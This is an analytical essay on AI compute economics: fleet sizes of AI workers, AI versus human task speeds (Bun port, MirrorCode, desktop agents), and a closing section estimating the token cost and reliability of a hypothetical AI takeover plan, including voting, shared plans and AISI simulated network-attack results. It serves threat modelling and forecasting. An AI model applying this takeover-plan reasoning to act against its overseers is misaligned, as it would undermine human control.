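Dean treats the number of copies and their speed as a trade-off that depends on memory. His example is a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 chips of a type he expects in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory. The parameters take up 5 terabytes per chip, leaving about 11 for the cache. That is enough for 440 copies per chip with 20,000 tokens of context each.

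| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per chip, 440 copies each | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| One model per 10 chips, 10 copies each | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times faster reduces the fleet's total output by 93%, so the fastest arrangement supports about a fifteenth as many AI workers as the slowest. Lengthening the context from 20,000 to 200,000 tokens would reduce output by a similar amount, 90%, because each chip would have room for only 44 copies, each still running at 45 tokens a second.

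Dean also explains why a company might not use all its chips for AI workers. In his forecast, AI researchers get 6% of the leading company's computing capacity and their experiments get 35%. If the researchers got a larger share, the company would have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. In a related argument published by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell says that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of virtual researchers and recombining their results could limit progress.

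The forecast depends heavily on Dean's expectation that AI research will shrink the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion within a year while its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human's. Without that improvement, the same chips would run far fewer copies, or much slower ones.

### Comparing the estimates

The estimates differ in what they count, which chips they include and what they assume about tokens:

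| Estimate | Result | What it counts | Chips | Assumption about tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 300,000 | copies of GPT-4 | those that trained GPT-4 | 10 a second per copy |
| Epoch AI, brain method | 100,000 | brains' worth of computation | OpenAI's, for running models | none |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 80 million | AI workers | the same | 240,000 per working day |
| Epoch AI, METR tasks | 2.4 to 24 million | AI workers | the same | 0.8 to 8 million per working day |
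| Epoch AI, combined | 7 million | AI workers | the same | about 2.7 million per working day (implied) |
| Dean | 1 million at 50 times human speed | copies | 6% of one company's, late 2027 | 500 words a second per copy |
| Li and Bye | 33 to 171 million | concurrent agents | all those made with memory shipped 2025–2027 | none per unit of human work |

The formula makes them comparable. The next table uses the lower of Dean's two figures and 35 tokens a second for Li and Bye's agents. The last column assumes ten times Epoch AI's median number of tokens per working day.

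| Fleet | Tokens per day | Workers at 240,000 tokens per day | At 2.7 million | At 27 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training chips | 0.26 trillion | 1.1 million | 96,000 | 9,600 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 19 trillion | 79 million | 7 million | 700,000 |
| 6% of one company, late 2027 | 22 trillion | 93 million | 8 million | 800,000 |
| World, memory shipped through 2027 | 100 to 520 trillion | 420 million to 2.2 billion | 37 to 190 million | 4 to 19 million |

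Each row falls more than a hundredfold from left to right with the same chips. The columns also treat all models alike, although a token from GPT-4 and one from a superintelligent AI in 2027 would not do the same amount of work. If a more capable model needs fewer tokens for a day's work, the relevant figure is in a column further to the left.

### Fleets that grow

Real fleets grow over time. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If tokens per human-hour also rose 3.3-fold a year, the number of AI workers would stay the same. A tenfold rise in tokens per human-hour would cancel about two years of hardware growth.

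The 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agent work would make up for such a rise in about a year and a half, but Epoch AI expects that growth to slow. The Russian article reports that moving from the H200 to the GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, and that moving next to Nvidia's VR200 should raise it about 2.2-fold.

The number of AI workers can also rise on the same chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms bring a roughly threefold gain each year on exam questions. If that also held for software work, a fleet that runs 7 million AI workers at a given level of ability would run about 21 million at that level a year later. The gain for long jobs could be much smaller.

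Customers may use up the extra capacity first. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. It cites Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Epoch AI assumes that most of these were input tokens, which leaves about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At GPT-5's lowest rate on METR's tasks, that would be enough to run one AI worker per employee. We can't tell from the token count alone whether Meta got that much extra work.

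### Do these AI workers meet an employer's standard?

By definition, an AI worker does only tasks that the AI can do. To find out how much real work this covers, Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to human work.

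In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate Epoch's work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including two newer ones that held the top places on Epoch AI's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

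A score of 65% means the work met about two-thirds of the grading criteria, not that the model is worth 65% of an employee. An article with sound data and a wrong conclusion might meet most of the criteria and still be unusable until somebody corrects it. The test is small and comes from one research organisation, and results could be better in fields such as software repair, where automatic tests can catch many errors.

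The number of people available to check and correct the work can also limit how many AI workers can be used. If each AI worker's daily output needed two hours of a person's time, 7 million AI workers would require 1.75 million people working full time. A company with 10,000 people available for this could use only 40,000 AI workers, even if its chips could run more.

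## Do reasoning models finish hard tasks faster than human experts?

On some large programming projects, AI agents have finished in hours or days what would probably take engineers weeks or months. But agents that worked by clicking through desktop software in 2025 could be many times slower than people. Most of the evidence compares a measured AI time with an estimated human time, and much of it leaves out failed attempts.

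### Tokens in sequence and in parallel

The wall-clock time of a task has two parts:

wall-clock time = tokens written one after another / tokens per second + waiting time

Waiting time covers the time spent waiting for tools, tests and replies from people, and the pause while a model reads new input. Suppose a task takes a million tokens and the model writes 50 a second. Writing them in a single chain takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. If 100 copies of the model can each write 10,000 tokens at the same time, the writing takes 200 seconds, or just over three minutes. The total computation is roughly the same because the number of tokens is the same.

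This works only if the problem splits into parts that don't depend on each other. Usually some of the work, such as making a plan, has to come first:

| Share of tokens in one chain | 1 copy | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.6 hours | 3.3 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 10% | 5.6 hours | 36 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 50% | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

If even a tenth of the tokens have to form one chain, going from 100 copies to 1,000 saves less than three minutes.

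Copies can also attempt the whole problem independently. If an attempt takes two hours and succeeds a quarter of the time, one copy trying repeatedly needs eight hours on average to solve the problem. Eight copies working at once have a 90% chance of solving it within two hours, for about twice the average cost, though someone still has to pick out the correct attempt.

A model that makes its attempts in sequence could learn from its failures. Epoch AI tested this with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. Mantell and Stewart report little evidence so far that the models learn from experience. If that holds for other work, running the attempts in parallel loses little.

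### AI times and human times

The table compares AI and human times for six tasks. The desktop example comes from *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025). The next two rows come from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR in which models rebuild existing programs. The last row is a project that Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

| Work | AI time | Human time | Basis of human time | Failed runs |
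|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | two sessions of 4.5 hours at most | the same limit | contest rule | one of six problems unsolved |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 2 to 32 hours | the same budgets | measured | use up part of the budget |
| Double-spacing two paragraphs | 12 minutes | under 30 seconds | estimate | not counted, single example |
| Rebuilding the program gotree | 14 hours | 2 to 17 weeks | estimate | not counted |
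| One of the largest MirrorCode tasks | 19 days | weeks to months | estimate | this run almost certainly failed |
| Porting Bun to another language | 11 days | about a year for three engineers | estimate | false starts counted, single project |

The first two rows are the fairest comparisons because people and AI had the same time limit. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, finishing one within minutes but taking up to three days on others. A year later, a version of its Gemini model solved five problems within the contest's time limit, partly by exploring several solutions at once. The model was fast enough for the contest, but this result doesn't show that it was faster than the best contestants.

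METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but the experts gained more from extra time. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts. The agents ran on 2024 models, so experts would probably need more time to overtake current agents.

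### Why desktop agents were slow

Abhyankar and colleagues looked for the cause of the delays by timing Agent S2, an open-source system, on a few dozen desktop tasks. The agent takes a screenshot, plans a step, clicks or types, and checks whether the step worked. Planning and checking, which both call a large model, together took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. The screenshots and the mouse and keyboard actions took only a few per cent.

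One task, setting up a user account with restricted access, took all 50 permitted steps and more than 40 minutes. Each model call included the history of all earlier steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Most of the time in these calls went to processing the input rather than generating the answer, so caching could save a lot of time as well as money.

Agents also took more steps than they needed. The first version of the study reported that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and Abhyankar and colleagues now give 2.7 to 4.3 times. But the newer figures aren't a simple count of steps. They divide an agent's success rate by its efficiency score:

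score = average of (r × human steps / agent steps) × (1 − average steps in failed runs / step limit)

Here r is 1 if the agent completes a task and 0 if it fails. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks, taking twice the necessary steps each time, and its failed runs use half the step limit on average. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%. Dividing 40% by 10% gives a ratio of 4, although the successful runs took only twice the necessary steps.

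The human step counts aren't typical either. They come from the shortest routes that two graduate students could find, and an ordinary user would sometimes take a longer one. The figure of 4.3 is also based on the assumption that a person can do several actions after one look at the screen, such as clicking on a cell, typing a formula and filling a column. Spreadsheet tasks needed an average of 13.2 actions, but only 4.5 groups when actions were combined in this way. Agents could save time by grouping actions too.

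Failed runs can waste a lot of time. Another agent, GTA1, had to make Bing the default search engine in a browser. Its planning model correctly decided to click on the list of search engines, but the smaller model that turned this plan into screen coordinates kept giving the wrong location. One such loop lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47, and the agent never completed the task.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) tested a desktop agent that normally uses a small model and calls a large one only when a monitor detects a risk of error. The agent kept most of the large model's accuracy and took much less time.

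Newer models can complete harder desktop tasks, but those tasks take far more steps. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. An agent making that many calls would have to average about 18 seconds per call to finish in 1.6 hours, including the time to think, act and look at the new screen. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, so even a very fast agent would leave work for a person to finish on the other four-fifths.

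### Rebuilding programs from scratch

Agents do much better when they can write code and test it themselves. In MirrorCode, a model has to reproduce a program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original program, and check its own version against a set of tests at any time, so it rarely has to wait for anyone.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in about 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours at 40 hours a week. The model was therefore 6 to 49 times as fast in working hours, and 24 to 204 times as fast in calendar time, which includes the engineer's nights and weekends.

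The best AI versions of gotree did not count as solving the task, because they passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and a solution must pass all of them. The model may also have seen gotree's source code during training, since the program is open source. Epoch AI found that models failed to rebuild some programs they seemed to have memorised and rebuilt others they showed no sign of having memorised, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results.

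The 19-day run cost $2,600. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, no model had solved any of the largest tasks when Epoch AI released the benchmark in June 2026, so this run must have failed if it was among those results. Nineteen days is 456 hours, or more than eleven 40-hour working weeks. An engineer might have finished the program in that many hours, since Mantell and Stewart give an estimate of weeks to months for the hardest programs.

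Such a long run would no longer fit the rules of Epoch AI's public leaderboard, which allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. At 50 tokens a second, a single chain could write only 30 million tokens in a week, so nearly all of the 10 billion would have to be text that the agent rereads on later turns. An agent that writes slowly could run out of time long before it runs out of tokens.

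### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, and at the peak around 64 copies of Claude were working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote or repaired code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.

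The copies wrote 690 million tokens, and the project cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He isn't a neutral judge, because he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5. He also says his team would never have done the port by hand, so there was no human schedule to compare it with.

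A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would need 160 days to produce 690 million tokens. Finishing in 11 days therefore required the equivalent of 14.5 copies writing without a break. On Sumner's estimate, the port took a thirty-third of the calendar time that the engineers would have needed. If an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, the saving divides into three parts:

- The copies spent about 3,800 hours writing, compared with 6,000 hours of work for the engineers. This makes the port 1.6 times faster.
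- An average of 14.5 copies wrote at once, compared with three engineers. This adds a factor of 4.8.
- The copies worked 168 hours a week, compared with about 38 for an engineer. This adds a factor of 4.4.

The first two factors depend on the assumed writing speed. At 100 tokens a second, they would be 3.1 and 2.4. But at either speed, most of the gain came from running many copies around the clock, and much less from each copy working faster than an engineer.

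Bun was well suited to parallel work. The old code specified what every part of the new program should do, and 1,448 separate files gave the copies plenty to work on at once. Bun also had a large set of tests that worked with either language. A project whose design is still undecided would have a longer sequential part.

Writing the code took only a small part of the time. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at that rate the million lines in the finished port would have taken 13 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation actually took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Testing on six combinations of operating system and processor then lasted from 8 to 14 May.

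### Why a speed advantage can shrink on harder tasks

Harder tasks often need more tokens for each hour of human work. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour a person would spend on a software task. At 50 tokens a second in a single chain, generating them takes between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours, so the model can be almost twice as fast as a person on one task and less than a fifth as fast on another. If tokens per human-hour rise tenfold, the model has to generate them ten times as fast or split the work across parallel chains to keep the same speed relative to a person.

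Failures increase the time further. Suppose a model takes one hour for a task that takes a person ten hours. If it succeeds half the time, sequential attempts take two hours on average, and the model is still five times as fast. If it succeeds 5% of the time, they take 20 hours on average, twice as long as the person. Running attempts in parallel can avoid the delay, but the extra attempts still cost money.

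A task that takes people a long time isn't always hard for a model. Even if Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 100 tokens a second for all 14 hours it spent on gotree, it would have used at most 63,000 tokens per estimated hour of human work, fewer than GPT-5 used on much shorter tasks. The toolkit has more than 40 commands, so writing it takes a person many hours even if no single command is very difficult. A model is more likely to lose its advantage when work takes people a long time because they have to try many ideas, as in RE-Bench.

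### Delays that more thinking can't remove

Some parts of a task take the same time however fast the model writes. Suppose a person needs ten hours for a task, including half an hour of waiting for tests. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast, as Dean forecasts for late 2027, would do the other nine and a half hours of work in about 11 minutes. With the half-hour wait for tests, the whole task would take about 41 minutes, so the AI would finish about 14 times as fast as the person.

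AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* avoids this confusion by defining speed as the time a task takes. Its "superhuman coder" finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, but doesn't necessarily write or think 30 times as fast. If a ten-hour task includes half an hour of tests, thinking faster can't make the coder finish more than 20 times as fast unless it also shortens the tests.

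The Bun port had several delays of this kind. Some tests took more than a minute, and one slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes because Sumner had forgotten to raise the server's disk speed. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Early on, the copies disrupted each other's work by setting aside or resetting changes in a shared folder. Sumner had to stop them and rewrite their instructions.

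Better equipment can remove some of these delays. A faster disk prevents the freezes, and more machines can run more tests at once. But more machines won't speed up an hour-long test that can't be split, an experiment that has to run for a week, or a decision that only a particular person can make.

Finishing sooner doesn't help if the necessary information hasn't arrived. *OSWorld 2.0* includes tasks in which a new email or chat message changes what the agent has to do. Agents often missed information that arrived partway through a task, or guessed when they should have asked the user. Guessing saves the time an agent would have spent waiting for an answer, but a person may later have to correct its work.

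People also had to supervise and check the Bun port. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading their output and changing their instructions. After he merged the new code on 14 May, the team addressed the findings of 11 rounds of automated security review and fixed 19 known faults that the port had introduced. On 8 July, version 1.4 was still available only as a test release, although Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the port since June. A port written by people would have needed testing too, so a fair comparison would measure how long each approach takes to produce a usable release.

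### Faster agents or more agents

A fixed number of chips can run fewer agents if each agent generates tokens faster. If Anthropic's fast mode costs twice as much because it uses twice the chip time per token, chips that can run 1,000 agents at the standard speed can run only 200 at 2.5 times that speed. The table uses a standard speed of 50 tokens a second and the 2.7 million tokens per working day implied by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

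| | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 1,000 | 200 |
| Tokens per second, each agent | 50 | 125 |
| Tokens per second, whole fleet | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| AI workers per agent | 1.6 | 4 |
| AI workers, whole fleet | 1,600 | 800 |
| Time to write a million tokens in one chain | 5.6 hours | 2.2 hours |

These figures hold if the agents write without a break. Each fast agent does the daily work of four people, but the fleet does half as much as before. If part of the higher price is profit, output falls by less.

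A company with many independent tasks gets more done at the standard speed. Fast mode makes more sense for a chain of reasoning that can't be split and that other work depends on. Even then, time spent waiting for other steps reduces the benefit. If the million-token task also includes five hours of tests, fast mode cuts the total from 10.6 hours to 7.2, a speedup of about 1.5 times, while each token takes twice the chip time.

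## Would a dangerous AI plan need expensive reasoning at every step?

A dangerous AI plan probably wouldn't need expensive reasoning at every step. On ordinary tasks, AI systems often do well by using a lot of compute on a few decisions and little on the rest. But none of the experiments tested a takeover plan, meaning a plan for AI systems to take control from people. They covered puzzles, software, web research and simulated network attacks, and almost none included an opponent who fought back.

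### A few hard decisions or a thousand

On one view, most steps in a long plan are routine, such as sending a message or ordering a part, and a few decisions determine whether the plan works. The average cost per step then stays low even if the model reasons at great length about those decisions. The opposing view is that a plan has few routine steps when people are resisting it. The situation is unfamiliar and changes with every move, so the model can't rely on what worked before and has to reason at length each time.

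Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps. A hard step takes a million tokens and a routine one 5,000. With 20 hard steps the total is

20 × 1,000,000 + 980 × 5,000 = 24.9 million tokens

If every step is hard, the total is a billion tokens, about 40 times as much. The table also converts tokens into working days, using the 2.7 million tokens per day implied by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, and into the time a single copy would take to write them at 50 tokens a second.

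| Hard steps | Total tokens | AI worker days | Writing time, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.9 million | 9 | 6 days |
| 100 | 104.5 million | 39 | 24 days |
| 500 | 502.5 million | 186 | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 370 | 231 days |

The 20 hard steps are 2% of the plan but use 80% of the tokens. If the routine steps used no tokens at all, the total would fall by only a fifth, while each extra hard step adds as many tokens as 200 routine ones.

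Neither total is prohibitive for one copy. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, the plan would cost about $250 with 20 hard steps and $10,000 with 1,000. The difference matters more when many copies work at once. A fleet that produces 19 trillion tokens a day could generate enough for about 760,000 of the cheaper plans in that time, or 19,000 of the expensive ones.

### Errors over a thousand steps

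Steps that use little reasoning help only if they are reliable. If the model can't recover from a failed step, a plan with n steps, each with probability p of success, succeeds with probability p^n.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 980 succeed | Steps before the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 38% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 91% | 6,931 |

The last column is ln(0.5) / ln(p), a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). A model that gets 199 of every 200 routine steps right would make about five errors in this plan. The 20 hard steps also have to succeed, and if each has a 95% chance, all 20 succeed only 36% of the time.

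Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models can carry out a plan someone else has written. They gave each model a list that paired common words with numbers. On every turn, the prompt gave a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

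One cause was the models' own mistakes. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the history, the further accuracy fell at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. In a test of how many steps a model could carry out in a single reply, GPT-5 with reasoning managed more than 2,100, compared with 432 for the next best, Claude Sonnet 4. A step that looks too simple to need reasoning may therefore be unreliable without it. The 5,000 tokens in the example leave room for some reasoning, so routine steps could still be cheap.

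Real agents may not fail at a constant rate. Ord accepted Hamilton's finding that their failure rate falls as a task goes on, which would make long plans more likely to succeed than the table suggests. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's success curves can't show this because, as Ord had noted, averaging easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the failure rate on each task is constant.

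Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The average is 5.5%, and at that rate the agent would complete 18% of 30-minute tasks. It actually completes 39%, nearly all from the easier half. The failure rate per minute therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

Zhao looked instead at repeated runs of the same tasks. In the older of two METR datasets, the failure rate of the five leading models seemed to rise during a task. This finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the same pattern could appear if the difficulty of tasks doesn't match the time humans need to complete them. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

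*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful starting point that experiments haven't confirmed. It also says long runs tend to end either well or very badly, with no reliable way to predict which.

### What error correction changes

A system can correct errors before it acts by making several model calls for each step and letting them vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling until one answer leads every other by v votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, the vote picks the right one with probability

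1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^v)

If each call is correct 99.5% of the time and an answer needs a lead of two votes, a step is correct 99.997% of the time. The chance that all 980 routine steps succeed then rises from 0.7% with one call per step to 97.6%. Each step averages about two calls, raising the plan's total from 24.9 million tokens to 29.9 million.

If a single attempt at each of the 20 hard steps is 95% reliable, voting until one answer leads by two raises the chance that all 20 succeed from 36% to 95%. It also raises the tokens used on those steps from 20 million to 44 million. With voting on every step, the whole plan uses 54 million tokens and succeeds 92% of the time. That is about twice as many tokens as the original plan used, but still far below a billion.

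Meyerson and colleagues used the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, made them all without an error, using a three-vote lead. Each call included only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. Because no call contained a long history of mistakes, the problem that Sinha and colleagues found didn't arise.

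The system also rejected answers that were badly formatted or reached 750 tokens. Long reasoning on such simple steps was usually a sign of confusion. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for most answers, but closer to one in ten for those above about 700 tokens.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting because the prompt supplied a winning strategy and every step had one correct answer. Voting also works only if the model is right more often than wrong. If it is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, requiring a two-vote lead lowers its accuracy to 31%. Copies of the same model may share a misconception about a hard decision, in which case voting won't help.

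Another way is to act, check the result and undo mistakes. A system that catches and repairs 98% of errors turns a 0.5% failure rate into 0.01%, which gives the 91% chance in the last row of the table. This works only if the steps can be undone and feedback arrives in time.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of feedback varied between benchmarks. Models could submit answers repeatedly, with or without being told whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On three of the other four benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

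### Strong planners and cheap executors

Many agent systems already use a planner to write the steps and an executor to carry them out. Some add a verifier, which can be a person, another model or ordinary software, as *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes. Developers can then pay for a strong model only where it helps most.

In *IPIGuard* (2025), a study of how to protect agents from malicious instructions in the data they read, planning took about 20% of the tokens. With GPT-4o mini as the executor, replacing the planner with o4-mini, a reasoning model, raised the success rate from 57% to 64%. The total cost rose from $6.73 to $7.99, so each success cost about 5% more.

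*The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) reverses the arrangement. A cheap model runs the whole task and consults a stronger one for decisions it can't settle. The advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long. With Claude Opus as the adviser, Claude Sonnet scored 2.7 points higher on a set of software tasks than it did alone, at 11.9% lower cost. Sonnet used adaptive thinking when it worked alone and no thinking when it had an adviser, so the adviser may not account for the whole difference.

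The smaller Claude Haiku scored 19.7% by itself on a web research test and 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. Sonnet alone scored considerably higher, but Haiku with an adviser cost 85% less per task, so each correct answer cost at most about a quarter as much. That suits a company with thousands of searches to run. For a plan that allows only one attempt, the stronger model's higher success rate could be worth far more than the saving.

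A good plan also needs an executor that follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a model chose one of four types of plan, and the task then went to software built for that type. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. The smaller gain on software repair suggests that real projects contain more steps that a better executor can't make routine.

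### Recognising a decisive step

The low total in the example assumes that the system knows which 20 steps are hard. If a model has to screen every step to find them, screening adds 5 million tokens to the plan at 5,000 tokens a step, or 100 million at 100,000 tokens a step. With the larger amount, the plan uses five times as many tokens as it would without screening.

The model can also make mistakes when it screens steps. If it wrongly flags a tenth of the routine steps as hard, it uses 98 million tokens on them. If it has a 95% chance of recognising each hard step, it has only a 36% chance of finding all 20. Because a missed hard step can ruin the plan, while a false alarm only wastes tokens, a cautious system would accept many false alarms, and its token use would move towards that of a plan with long reasoning at every step.

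Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, offer some evidence that decisive points are rare. They measured how uncertain a model was about each token it wrote, using the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ p_j × log(p_j)

Here p_j is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. Of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems, about half had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.67. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" or "since", where the reasoning could branch. Most of the low-entropy tokens continued a word, phrase or formula.

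Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME when trained this way than when trained on all the tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters did about the same either way. Training on the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse.

The study supports the idea that a few choices steer the result. It doesn't show that a system can handle the rest with little computation, because tokens in a mathematics solution are not steps in a plan, and each token takes about the same computation. Uncertainty takes almost no extra computation to measure, but it is an imperfect warning because a model that is confidently wrong about a decisive step would show none.

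Recognizing what a task needs seems easier when the tasks are familiar. *MAO-ARAG* (2025) trained small models to decide which steps a question-answering system should take. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed almost as well as one with 7 billion. But the general models in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* didn't reliably choose the best type of plan. In tests by Sun and colleagues, models that chose the reasoning effort from a task's description did no better than chance.

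Current models also differ widely in how well they keep costs down. *CostBench* (2025) tested whether agents could find the cheapest series of tool calls. When the task needed eight calls, even GPT-5 found it less than 75% of the time. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) gave models 106 problems with several solutions at different prices. Gemini 3 Pro was right more than 91% of the time and had the lowest average cost, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse and spent considerably more.

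### One plan, many copies

A plan needs extended reasoning only once if many copies of the AI can use it. If 100 copies share the reasoning for the same 20 hard decisions, each copy's share is 200,000 tokens. Including its own routine steps, each copy then uses 5.1 million tokens, compared with 24.9 million if it reasoned through those decisions itself.

Sharing would help even if all 1,000 steps needed long reasoning. One copy could use a billion tokens to work them out, and 100 copies could then carry them out at 5,000 tokens a step. That averages 15 million tokens per copy, including its share of the initial billion. The opposing view therefore holds only if the steps are difficult and either each copy faces a different situation or the same situation keeps changing.

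Software can also make a plan reusable. In *PlanCompiler* (2026), a model writes a structured plan, which ordinary software checks and turns into a fixed program. The system solved 278 of 300 tasks at 0.13 cents per success, while GPT-4.1 solved 202 at 1.06 cents. Part of the saving came from using a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, as the planner. Running the finished program again should not use any additional tokens.

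The benefit of sharing a plan shrinks quickly when copies face different circumstances. If five of the 20 hard decisions depend on each copy's circumstances, the number of tokens needed per copy doubles to about 10 million. A single wrong assumption in a shared plan could also stop all 100 copies, which would fail at different points if they had independent plans.

Several copies of an AI could each attempt the whole plan, or they could divide it among themselves. *on economics of a s i agents*, a forum post, argues that dividing it is worse than having one agent retry, because every new agent starts at the high failure rate found early in a task. The argument assumes that the failure rate falls as an agent continues, which Zhao disputes. It also doesn't hold for the Towers of Hanoi, where using a new call for every move helped prevent errors.

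### Token budgets in simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the closest available evidence on long adversarial tasks. In one test, The Last Ones, an agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues, also at AISI, found that a newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score before the limit, while three of the other four models they tested were still improving at the limit.

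No model finished the test with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Spread evenly over the 32 steps, that is nearly a million tokens each, as many as a hard step in the example uses. But the budget counts all the text a model rereads as well as what it writes, and each "step" is a milestone that may take many actions. The published results also don't break down token use by step, so a few steps may have used most of the tokens, or every step may have used many.

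For 78 of its own short security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time the task takes a person. Tokens rose with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The tokens needed per hour of human-equivalent work would therefore stay the same or fall. AISI's rounded examples rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's. AISI has yet to publish the full analysis, and the comparison leaves out failed runs.

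Reliable success requires a larger increase in the token budget. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete tasks that take people about 40 minutes with an 80% success rate. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens extended that to tasks of about four hours. The budget grew 20-fold and the task length sixfold, so the token budget per hour of human work roughly tripled.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate on its security tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. About 8% of the tasks took between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average.

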